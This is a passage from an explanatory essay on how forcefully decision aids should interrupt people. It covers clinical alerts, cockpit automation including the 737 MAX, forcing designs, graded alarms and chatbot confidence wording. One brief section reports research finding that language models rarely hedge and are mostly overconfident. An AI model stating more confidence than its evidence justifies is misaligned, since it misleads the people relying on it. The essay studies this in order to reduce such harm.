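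The updates made the advice less assertive but also helped pilots judge which advice to doubt, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from lower assertiveness. Still, the result was better than what Villavicencio and colleagues found when they displayed a model's uncertainty about its medical answers. One reason may be that a pilot soon feels whether a response is working, while someone who reads a chatbot's answer about a drug may never find out if it was wrong.

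### Pop-ups that doctors dismiss

Forceful delivery can also lead people to ignore a message. In a simulation, 20 physicians made decisions about ordering medical scans for 11 patients. Some got a pop-up that interrupted them when they ordered a scan that seemed inappropriate. The others had a chart that stayed on the screen, with annotations giving stronger or weaker guidance depending on the patient. Physicians ordered inappropriate scans 34% of the time with the pop-ups and 18% of the time with the annotated chart (p < .001).

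The gentler design led to better decisions, but physicians also found it easier to understand, more transparent about how the algorithm worked and more clinically relevant, and any of these could explain the difference. The experiment had no group without help, so it can't show whether physicians made worse decisions with the pop-ups than they would have made alone. The percentages also combine right and wrong guidance, although physicians particularly preferred the chart when the guidance was ambiguous or based on inaccurate data.

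If most of the guidance was sound, the physicians with pop-ups did worse mainly because they overrode good advice. The pilots made nearly the opposite mistake by following bad advice. The physician experiment is therefore good evidence against pop-ups but weak evidence that assertiveness makes wrong advice more harmful.

### A block on two drugs

Hospitals have tried more forceful interjections in the care of real patients. Penn Medicine describes a trial by Brian Strom, who expected a more assertive alert to work better than ordinary warnings, which doctors often ignore. His team chose the combination of warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which makes patients on warfarin much more likely to bleed.

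When a clinician ordered one of these drugs for a patient already taking the other, the prescribing program blocked the order. The message was also worded forcefully, describing the combination as "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. Strom's team called this a "nearly hard stop". Clinicians could get past it by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular type of pneumonia.

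The trial randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians either to the block or to the hospitals' usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned to warn them. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, report that clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, the desired response, after 57% of the blocks, compared with 13.5% in the control group. They add that clinicians with the block were 88% less likely to reorder, but this seems to come from an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference when an event is common. Going by the percentages, clinicians with the block reordered about half as often (43% against 87%).

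The university's ethics board stopped the trial after six months because the block had interfered with the treatment of four patients. One got warfarin a day late and another got it three days late. A third got the antibiotic three days late, and a fourth, who was critically ill, didn't get it when it was needed to prevent an infection. None of the four was harmed by this, but the alerts involved only 52 patients, so about one in 13 had a problem serious enough to worry the board. The same board had at first questioned the trial because it was so sure the block would work that it thought withholding it from the control group might be unethical.

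The alert was right about the drug interaction, which Strom calls "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter". But some patients need both drugs, including some people with HIV, and others need one of them urgently. For these patients, the block pointed prescribers towards a worse action, even though the facts behind it were correct.

The trial's measure of success couldn't detect this. If a clinician gave up on an antibiotic that the patient urgently needed and didn't reorder it within ten minutes, the trial counted that as a desired response. The 57% therefore measures how often clinicians obeyed the block, not how often they prescribed well. Strom and Schinnar acknowledge that the trial can't show whether the bleeding it prevented outweighed the delays it caused.

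The block was both more forceful and less flexible than a phone call, so the trial can't show that the force caused the harm. A pharmacist on the phone can listen to the doctor's reasons and agree that this patient needs both drugs. A program that blocked the order but recognised more of the legitimate exceptions might have been just as forceful and caused fewer delays.

The block also became less effective over time. Clinicians gave the desired response most often in the first three months and less and less often after that, though the two groups still differed at the end.

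### Correct alerts and higher death rates

A larger trial suggests that an alert may do serious harm even when it is almost always correct. In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) studied 6,030 patients in six Yale New Haven Health System hospitals who met the criteria for acute kidney injury, a sudden drop in how well the kidneys filter the blood. For a random half, a pop-up appeared when a doctor or other clinician who could write orders opened the patient's record. It kept appearing until that person agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis, and then stayed silent for 48 hours.

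Overall, the alert made no difference. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with the alert and 20.9% of those without it had died, started dialysis or developed worse kidney injury. But the death rates differed by type of hospital.

| Hospitals | Patients | Deaths with the alert | Deaths without the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals | 5,265 | 7.9% | 9.0% |
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 765 | 15.6% | 8.6% |
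| All six | 6,030 | 8.9% | 8.9% |

The difference in the non-teaching hospitals is alarming, and one that large would rarely arise by chance (P = 0.003). Before the trial, the death rate among similar patients in these hospitals was also 8.6%. Wilson and colleagues conclude that the alert may have harmed patients there.

There are good reasons to doubt it, though. The researchers had planned to check whether the effect varied between hospitals, but they grouped the hospitals by teaching status only after seeing the results. Also, if both effects are real, the alert prevented about as many deaths as it caused. Based on the death rates without the alert, about 27 more patients than expected died with it in the non-teaching hospitals, and about 28 fewer died with it in the teaching hospitals. The apparent benefit could more easily be due to chance (P = 0.18), but anyone who accepts the harm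 has to explain why the same alert didn't harm the 5,265 patients in the teaching hospitals.

The researchers checked whether clinicians had given too much intravenous fluid, whether other alerts had worn them out and whether it mattered which staff received the alert. None of these explained the deaths. The researchers suggest that the pop-ups may have distracted staff from more important care or pushed them to do something unnecessary, and that teaching hospitals may have better safeguards against such mistakes.

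The alert was almost always right about the diagnosis. Only 11 of the 6,030 patients turned out not to have kidney injury, because of laboratory errors. The alert gave no advice tailored to the patient, so any harm it did probably came from drawing attention or prompting treatment that didn't suit the case. Because the trial compared a pop-up with no pop-up, it can't show whether a less intrusive alert would have been safer.

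Later research gives little support to the idea that these alerts kill people. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts weren't associated with lower mortality, but they were associated with a lower risk of the injury getting worse.

A later trial, *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults With Acute Kidney Injury* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024), is more informative about assertiveness. It analysed 2,208 patients in a Chinese teaching hospital. The alert was sent to the clinician's phone at most three times per patient. It listed what the condition required, such as stopping unnecessary drugs that can damage the kidneys, but didn't block anything.

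| Care after the alert | Yale pop-up | Chinese phone message |
|---|---|---|
| Intravenous fluids, with the alert | 38.4% | 82.6% |
| Intravenous fluids, without the alert | 34.8% | 61.8% |
| Urine test, with the alert | 17.0% | 36.2% |
| Urine test, without the alert | 14.9% | 13.0% |

The phone message changed care far more than the pop-up did, although it was easier to ignore. Whether a message includes instructions may matter more than how much it interrupts people. This is consistent with the icing experiment, where instructions had more influence than a diagnosis. But the hospitals differed in many other ways, and the Chinese trial measured care over two days instead of one.

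The extra care didn't improve patients' outcomes, even though the alert was accurate and its general advice was sensible. Kidney function was about the same in both groups, and 19.9% of patients with the alert died in hospital, compared with 17.7% of those without it (P = 0.19).

### When the system takes the controls

A takeover, the most assertive level, doesn't need to persuade anyone. The Boeing 737 MAX had software that lowered the nose if it seemed to be pointing too steeply into the oncoming air. The software relied on a single sensor to measure this angle. In the two crashes that killed 346 people, in 2018 and 2019, events followed roughly the same sequence:

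1. The sensor gave a falsely high reading, as if the aircraft were close to a stall.
2. The software moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.
3. The pilots used switches on their control columns to bring the nose back up.
4. The reading was still wrong, so a few seconds later the software pushed the nose down again.

The pilots could tell that the nose was going down when it shouldn't, and they fought it. They didn't trust the machine too much, so automation bias doesn't describe what happened, and better calibrated trust wouldn't have prevented it.

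The pilots had no clear account of what was opposing them. Boeing hadn't described the software in the manual that the first crew used, and no message showed that it was active. The false reading also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, so one broken sensor gave the crews several misleading signals at once.

Pilots could stop the software by cutting the power to the motor that moved the tail. On the day before the first crash, another crew did this in the same aircraft, with the same fault, and landed safely with help from an extra pilot in the cockpit. This is a single flight, but it suggests that the sensor fault was manageable and that the software's repeated takeovers made it fatal. The crew in the second crash also cut the power, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they apparently couldn't move the tail by hand.

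An override is therefore of limited use if people find it too late. Jalaeian and colleagues similarly argue that people need both the ability and the time to intervene. They warn that people overloaded with other tasks will be held responsible for automated actions they can't control.

The crashes are strong evidence that a wrong takeover can be disastrous, but they don't show how often takeovers do harm, because flights on which automation prevented a stall don't lead to accident reports.

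### What a quieter system would miss

Ground-proximity warnings are the usual example of an assertive system that saves lives. When an airliner is about to fly into the ground, the system sounds an alarm and plays a recorded command to pull up. Crashes of this kind became much rarer after regulators began requiring the warnings in the 1970s, although better radar and navigation also helped. A very forceful command is worthwhile here even if it is sometimes wrong, because a false warning usually wastes a few minutes and some fuel, while a missed one can kill everyone on board.

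A system that stays silent can also be deadly. Bragg and colleagues discuss an American Eagle flight that rolled out of control in icing conditions near Roselawn, Indiana, in October 1994. The flight recorder stored 96 measurements, many of them relevant to the accident, but the crew had none of them in time to use them. In the survey of regional pilots, 93% said that they detected ice mainly by looking for it. They can't see the tail from the cockpit, and they have to suspect ice before they think of looking. An aid that pilots must consult won't help those who don't suspect a problem.

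Doctors overlook things too. Wilson and colleagues note that staff record acute kidney injury in fewer than half of the patients who have it. Doctors may also fail to respond when a prescribing program warns them about a problem. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, attribute the modest results of earlier drug-interaction alerts to doctors' low response to them. Alerts that demand a response can do better. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, correct alerts of this kind prevented most of the cases in which students missed a dangerous order.

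*Assessment of 3 standards-based clinical decision support (CDS) tools* describes hospital alerts that say "Please assess" instead of something like "Risk may be assessed in some patients". The designers chose this wording because earlier research had found that definite statements make alerts more effective. This presumably means that more people do what the alert recommends, so the same wording would also make people more likely to follow a recommendation that doesn't fit the patient.

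Assertiveness does have benefits, but they come from the same source as its harms. In the icing experiment, accurate information lowered the stall rate by 12 percentage points and inaccurate information raised it by 59. A designer can't keep the first effect and remove the second just by changing how assertive the system is.

### Where along the scale the harm rises

The average harm from a wrong interjection depends on how often it takes effect and how much damage it does when it does. If a is the share of wrong interjections that people act on, or that the system carries out itself, and d is the average damage each of these causes, then:

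average harm per wrong interjection = a × d

More assertiveness doesn't always raise a. People dismiss an alarm more easily when it sounds constantly, which may be why the physicians who ordered scans overrode their pop-ups. The clearest rise comes when a system tells people what to do about a situation instead of just describing it. Even there, the evidence is mainly the icing experiment, with some support from the comparison of kidney alerts.

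There is also a limit to how far *a* can rise. Pilots with inaccurate icing information already stalled 89% of the time, so a more insistent display could hardly have made them stall much more often. Near that limit, extra force does harm mainly by raising *d*, because people lose the chance to correct the mistake. A doctor who wrongly accepts a suggestion can change the order an hour later, but one whose order the computer has blocked must first reach a pharmacist by phone. The pilots of the 737 MAX had only minutes to correct the system's mistake.

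The seven-level scale doesn't capture this harm well because it ranks interjections without regard to their content. A form that blocks a prescription until the doctor enters the patient's weight is a hard stop, but it contains no claim about the patient and can hardly mislead anyone. A quiet "low risk" label is two levels lower but much more likely to mislead. Forceful interjections are dangerous when they carry a conclusion that may be wrong for the case at hand, and when people can't quickly refuse or undo them.

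The largest gap in the evidence is the middle of the scale, where most hospital and office software operates. None of these studies compared the same wrong message in two forms, one that people could ignore and one that stopped their work. This would be unethical with real patients but easy in a simulator. Lyell's students couldn't continue until they had responded to a false alert, and they often withheld a safe drug. If another group had seen the same false alerts as notes in the margin, comparing the groups would have separated the harm caused by the interruption from the harm caused by the message.

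## Designs that limit the damage

Jalaeian and colleagues advise designers to use the "minimum viable" assertiveness and to weigh the danger that an interjection will mislead. Some assertiveness is necessary, because a system with none would never interject and so couldn't help. Designers can use the formula behind break-even accuracy to judge when more assertiveness is worth the risk.

### Choosing a level of assertiveness

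Each level of assertiveness has its own benefit when the interjection is right, B, and its own harm when it is wrong, H. If p is again the chance that it is right, its average value at that level is:

pB − (1 − p)H

Suppose a hospital could present the same warning as a number on a screen, a recommendation or a hard stop. The benefits and harms in this table are invented.

| Level | Benefit when right | Harm when wrong | Value at p = 0.9 | Value at p = 0.7 | Value at p = 0.5 |
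|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying | 4 | 1 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Recommending | 7 | 5 | 5.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Hard stop | 9 | 12 | 6.9 | 2.7 | −1.5 |

With these numbers, the hard stop is best when the warning is right more than 78% of the time. A recommendation is best between 57% and 78%, and a plain display between 20% and 57%. Below 20%, the hospital should leave the warning out.

Break-even accuracy alone would be a poor guide here. If the warning is right 60% of the time, the hard stop has a value of 0.6, so it beats having no aid. But a recommendation has a value of 2.2 and a plain display 2.0. A hospital that only compared the hard stop with no aid would approve it and lose most of the possible benefit. The better test is whether each step up in force pays for itself:

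p × extra benefit > (1 − p) × extra harm

Replacing a recommendation with a hard stop adds 2 to the benefit and 7 to the harm, so a hard stop is worthwhile only if the warning is right much more often than it is wrong.

In practice, nobody knows p exactly. If the hospital tries the warning on 100 past cases and it is right in 80, the true figure could plausibly be from 71% to 87%, a range that includes the point where the best level changes. At 80%, the hard stop comes out slightly ahead, 4.8 to 4.6. But the estimate is more likely to be too high than too low, because designers tend to test a system on the kinds of cases they built it for. Each ten-point drop in p takes 2.1 off the hard stop's value, 1.2 off the recommendation's and only 0.5 off the display's. So when two levels are nearly equal, the gentler one is the safer choice.

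It's also a problem if p varies from case to case. Suppose the warning is right 95% of the time in the four-fifths of cases that are ordinary, and 20% of the time in the rest, which are unusual. The overall rate is still 80%, and the hard stop is still worth 4.8 on average, but it gains 7.95 in each ordinary case and loses 7.8 in each unusual one. If the program could detect the unusual cases and give no warning, the average would rise to about 6.4. But a brittle system is often worst at detecting these cases. Jalaeian and colleagues write that automation can't reliably determine when it is out of step with the world.

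They also suggest matching a display's form to how uncertain the situation is. When uncertainty is low, they favour numbers, icons and pop-ups that appear under set conditions. When it is high, they prefer graphs and continuous data that stay on the screen. This is sensible, since a pop-up depends on the designer correctly predicting when people will need it.

Measuring the benefits and harms would require testing people and machine together. Jalaeian and colleagues don't supply such measurements. They revised their rules using practitioners' feedback, but say the rules still need empirical evaluation.

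### Criticising a solution instead of proposing one

Designers can also try to make wrong interjections less harmful without changing how often they occur. One way is to have the computer wait until the person has a full or partial solution and then comment on it. A report by DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, calls these programs critiquing systems and notes that they can work with limited knowledge. For example, a program doesn't need to be able to plan a whole flight to detect that a route ends at a closed airport.

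In the flight-planning experiment, pilots who received a finished route skipped a decision that would have made them look closely at the storm. A critic comments after the person has made that decision, so the person has already looked at the evidence and has a basis for judging whether the comment makes sense.

Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, tested a critic with medical technologists who had to identify antibodies in blood. Over four cases, the group with the critic made significantly fewer misdiagnoses than the group with no decision support (p < 0.000005). Guerlain and colleagues also report a "trend" towards better performance in one case where the program's knowledge wasn't fully adequate.

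That last result is encouraging, because a wrong or incomplete machine usually leaves people worse off. But it is a trend in a single case, so it is safest to conclude only that the critic did no obvious harm on a case it wasn't equipped to handle. The experiment also can't show that criticising is better than proposing, because it compared the critic with no support rather than with a program that used the same knowledge to propose answers. Guerlain and colleagues do, however, contrast their result with the trouble people usually have recovering from a brittle system's reasoning.

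The drug alerts that Lyell and colleagues tested were also a kind of critique, since they responded to an order, but when the alerts were false, nearly two-thirds of the students withheld a safe drug. This may be because the scenarios supplied the orders, so the students had no reasoning of their own to weigh against the alert, whereas the technologists had worked through the case. If so, a critic protects people much better when they have reasoned their way to an answer instead of just clicking on one.

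Silence can also mislead, because someone who gets no criticism may conclude that the plan is sound when the program lacks the information to detect its flaws.

The main drawback of a critic is that the pilot still has to draw the route, and saving that work may be why the airline wanted a computer. A critic that waits for a finished plan may also make the pilot redo most of it, while one that comments on every step interrupts constantly.

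### Thinking before seeing the advice

A program that proposes answers can still make people think first. Doctors have long used checklists and diagnostic time-outs to interrupt snap judgements, and psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them on people receiving advice from a simulated AI.

The participants, recruited online, looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a low-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavour. The AI was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else, a mistake participants could spot by looking at the photograph.

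Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, with or without a note about its confidence. Others used one of the forcing designs:

- They had to click a button to see the suggestion.
- They had to answer first, and could then revise their answer.
- They had to wait 30 seconds while the screen claimed that the AI was processing the image.

The analysis covered 199 people, each of whom tried two of the study's designs. The table combines the three forcing designs, which didn't differ significantly from one another.

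| Result | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Also chose the best substitute, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Also chose the best substitute, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient. They also cut the share who copied the AI's wrong choice from 64% to 48%. But people with no AI still did far better on the same questions, so forcing people to think removed less than half the harm.

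It's surprising that answering first worked no better than clicking a button. If early suggestions do harm mainly by framing the problem, people who had already committed to an answer should have been the best protected. The experiment may have been too small to detect a difference, or perhaps any small obstacle is enough to remind people that the choice is theirs.

Buçinca and colleagues also report a trade-off between effectiveness and popularity, which Moghaddam and Alipour repeat in their later review, but the evidence is mixed. Although people found the forcing designs significantly more complex, they trusted and liked them only slightly less, and those differences weren't statistically significant. The correlations are clearer evidence, since people who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when its AI was wrong. That could mean that effort makes a design unpopular, or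 that trusting people like most designs and check the AI's answers less.

The forcing designs also helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, they raised the share of completely correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which wasn't a significant change. Both groups improved by a similar amount on the simpler task of finding the right ingredient. So forced reflection seems to get most people to recheck the plate, but it can't make all of them work through the whole problem.

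A much larger body of evidence seems to support the opposite design. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) cites an analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 clinical studies, which found that clinicians who saw the AI's output while making their judgement did better than those who judged first and saw it afterwards. Senior clinicians gained almost nothing from seeing it afterwards. Moghaddam and Alipour add that the law tends to favour having clinicians judge first.

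The two findings are compatible if they measure different things. A clinician who has already decided will probably give too little weight to any advice, good or bad. This lowers average accuracy when the machine is usually right, but helps in the cases where it is wrong. Buçinca and colleagues found no difference over all questions. If a hospital's main problem is that doctors ignore good advice, asking them to commit to an answer first will make the problem worse.

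A comparison across 52 studies can also reflect other differences between them, such as the difficulty of the cases, but it is strong enough to rule out "always decide first" as a general rule. The case for deciding first is strongest where the machine's errors are rare but very harmful, and people can recognise them if they look.

### Putting the output next to the evidence

People can reject a wrong output only if something contradicts it. Jalaeian and colleagues want displays to show the state of the world, the machine's interpretation of it and how the two differ. In one of their examples, a self-driving car with mud on its sensors mistakes a clear road for one full of obstacles. The words "obstacle ahead" give a passenger nothing to check. If the screen marked the supposed obstacles on the picture from a clean camera, the passenger could see that the road there was empty.

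The nurse study shows that keeping patients' readings on the screen beside the machine's risk percentage isn't enough, because comparing the two takes work. A display might work better if it plotted the risk score directly beneath the heart rate, on the same time axis. A score that stayed flat while the heart rate climbed would then look wrong at a glance.

In the experiment on ordering medical scans, an annotated chart worked better than pop-ups. This result gives the idea some support, though the chart had other advantages too.

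Jalaeian and colleagues also suggest showing which information is available to the machine only, the person only, both or neither. A nurse can see that a patient is grey and sweating, while a monitor can't. If the screen lists what the model leaves out, the nurse knows when to give extra weight to what she sees. Moghaddam and Alipour cite a related finding by Cabrera and colleagues that describing how an AI generally behaves improved people's choices about when to rely on it. Such descriptions have the advantage that people can learn them before a shift starts.

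This remedy depends on evidence independent of the machine's output. In the 737 MAX crashes, a display that set the software's action beside the faulty sensor's reading would have shown the two agreeing. Pilots would have needed the reading from the second sensor, on the other side of the aircraft, to see that something was wrong.

The remedy also takes up screen space and reading time. It does little for people who can't interpret the data, such as a member of the public who asks a chatbot about a drug and is shown a table of trial results.

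### Alarms that show how likely they are to be right

Most alarms are either on or off, so a near-certain emergency sounds the same as a borderline reading. McFarlane, Doig and colleagues describe how device alarms overload hospital nurses, who often miss them as a result. A graded alarm, sometimes called a likelihood alarm, uses different signals for different degrees of danger.

For 10,000 patients, the monitor from the discussion of false alarms sounded 585 alarms, 90 of them true. Suppose a stricter threshold would catch 60 of the patients in danger and set off 50 false alarms. The designers could use a loud alarm for patients above the stricter threshold and a quiet signal for those above only the lower one.

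| Signal | In danger | Safe | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loud alarm | 60 | 50 | 55% |
| Quiet signal | 30 | 445 | 6% |
| Nothing | 10 | 9,405 | 0.1% |

The monitor is no more accurate than before and flags the same 585 patients. But a nurse who hears the loud alarm now has a better than even chance of finding an emergency, instead of about one in seven. She can go to those 110 patients immediately and look in on the other 475 during her rounds. The single alarm left out this information, even though the monitor's scores already contained it.

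Staff may stop responding to the quiet signal, which is false 94% of the time, and 30 patients in danger depend on it. Whether the graded alarm saves lives overall depends on whether staff reach the first 60 patients sooner, and on how many of the other 30 they would have reached in time with a single alarm. A ward where staff already ignore most alarms risks little by switching to a graded one.

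McGuirl and Sarter's icing experiment is encouraging because pilots stalled less often when they could see how confident the aid was. However, those pilots had a few signals to follow. A ward may have dozens of devices, and giving each one two alert levels would double the number of sounds to learn. Jalaeian and colleagues recommend giving related signals a shared colour or timbre and varying their pattern or intensity, so that a nurse could recognise the device from the timbre and the urgency from the rhythm.

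### Wording that matches the evidence

The chatbot equivalent of a graded alarm is an answer that sounds only as certain as it deserves to. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, lists several ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors, including expressing uncertainty, controlling side effects, staying within bounds and giving users what they need to make informed decisions (OpenAI, 2025).

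Controlling side effects and staying within bounds matter most for assistants that act without being asked. Deleting the wrong file does the same damage however hesitant the assistant sounds, so an assistant needs limits on what it may do even if its wording is honest.

Microsoft's *Define output requirements by experience type*, a guide for designers, turns similar ideas into tests. An output fails if it "uses stronger confidence than the evidence justifies" or presents guesses as facts. It also fails if the assistant goes ahead without essential details instead of asking for them. The guide calls for stricter standards where the consequences are greater, which agrees with the calculation for choosing a level, where p has to rise as H rises.

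A model may not follow a rule even when it is written down. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) measured how well OpenAI's models complied with the Model Spec, using 596 short test prompts that covered 225 of its clauses. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, scored each response from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant.

| Model | Compliant responses |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
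| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Guo and Wolfe report improvements in honesty and transparency, but the overall rates cover the whole document, including style and sensitive topics. A model could score 87% and still sound too sure whenever it was wrong. The tests also use simple, everyday requests and leave out agents that take actions, which OpenAI checks separately. OpenAI has since released newer models.

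Moghaddam and Alipour cite *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), which found that models rarely hedged unless prompted and were mostly overconfident when they expressed a level of confidence.

Even a well-placed statement of confidence may not help much. In the meal experiment, some people saw the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever it was unsure. They did not do significantly better than people who saw only the explanation.

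A more promising approach is to express doubt in the answer itself. A program can list every diagnosis it can't rule out, instead of naming one and adding "70% sure". A statistical method called conformal prediction makes the list just long enough to include the right answer in, say, 90% of cases. The list may grow from one item to perhaps five as the model's uncertainty increases. Moghaddam and Alipour cite experiments by Cresswell and colleagues in which such lists improved people's decisions. They also cite work on robots that use the same method to decide when to ask a human for help.

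A list of five options is hard to follow blindly because the person still has to choose. But the 90% figure is an average over cases like those the designers used to set up the method. In unfamiliar cases, the list can be wrong even when it is short and suggests high confidence. The radiologists who saw GPT-4's ranked list were also the most likely to match its errors, though that list always had five items, so its length did not indicate the model's confidence.

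### An override that people can use in time

As a last resort, people need to be able to stop the machine. Jalaeian and colleagues distinguish this from helping people break free of the machine's influence on their thinking. This second protection is also needed because people won't use an override button if they don't realise that anything is wrong.

An override changes the calculation for choosing a level. Take the invented hard stop at p = 0.7, which had a value of 2.7 and lost to the recommendation's 3.4. Suppose the hospital adds a quick way past it, and that overriding it leaves the patient no better or worse off than with no aid. If w is the share of wrong stops that staff override and r the share of right ones, the value becomes:

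p(1 − r)B − (1 − p)(1 − w)H

If staff override half of the wrong stops and a tenth of the right ones, the value rises to about 3.9, making the hard stop the best choice. If they override half of both, it falls to about 1.4. In this example, the override helps only if staff override right stops less than 57% as often as wrong ones. An easy override is therefore most useful when the other remedies have already helped people see which stops are wrong.

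Doctors could override the block on prescribing warfarin with the antibiotic, but only slowly and for limited reasons. Letting them type any clinical reason into a box would have been quicker, but it would also have made it easier for a doctor in a hurry to type nonsense and go ahead with a dangerous combination.

The time available matters as much as the button. An override works only if:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the damage is permanent

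The 737 MAX pilots knew the nose was dropping but not why. Jalaeian and colleagues recommend that a display always show what mode an automated system is in, what its goal is and what will make it change. A message that the software was lowering the nose because of a high sensor reading might have saved the pilots more time than a better switch.

Staffing also matters. Jalaeian and colleagues argue that people should be able to do the task, if necessary, without fully using the automation. Otherwise they depend on it whether they trust it or not. That requirement conflicts with a common reason for buying automation, to let fewer people do more work. If a hospital installs a monitoring system and then doubles the number of patients per nurse, the nurses are still officially able to override the system but don't have time to do it.

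### Do these measures slow people down and weaken good advice?

A manager might object that most advice from a good system is right, and that a design that makes people hesitate over wrong advice will also make them hesitate over right advice. This objection is serious, and testing it requires studies that report results for right and wrong advice separately.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment with medical questions, first-person hedges helped people resist the AI's wrong answers without making people less accurate when the AI was right, probably because they could search the web for a better source. Vaguer hedges seemed to make correct advice slightly less helpful.

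Villavicencio and colleagues' single uncertainty score was less successful. If anything, people did worse with it whether the AI was right or wrong.

Buçinca and colleagues report accuracy for all questions and for those the AI got wrong. The AI was right three-quarters of the time, so a rough calculation also gives accuracy for the questions it got right. On those, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time when the advice appeared immediately and 67% of the time with the forcing designs. Forced reflection therefore lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by 19 when the AI was wrong.

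At those rates, forcing people to think raises overall accuracy if the AI is right less than about 79% of the time. If the AI is right 90% of the time, forced reflection would lower overall accuracy by 2 to 3 points. So the manager's argument is reasonable, at least if all errors are equally bad. If following a wrong suggestion is three times as bad as missing a right one, forced reflection is worthwhile as long as the AI is right less than about 92% of the time.

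There may be less speed to lose than the objection assumes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled three studies of how long clinicians took and found no overall difference. The average was 0.4 minutes more, but the true average could be anywhere from about 4 minutes less to 5 minutes more, so the result is inconclusive. They also found factual errors in roughly 26% to 36% of cases even where documentation quality had improved, and they recommend interfaces that show uncertainty and help people verify the output.

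Some safeguards are too slow for some jobs. A pilot who is about to stall can't wait 30 seconds for advice. In an office, a 30-second wait before each of 100 decisions would add 50 minutes, and in the meal experiment the forcing designs produced only about one more right answer per 100 questions. But waiting did no better than having people click a button to see the advice, which takes a second, so a designer might as well try the button first.
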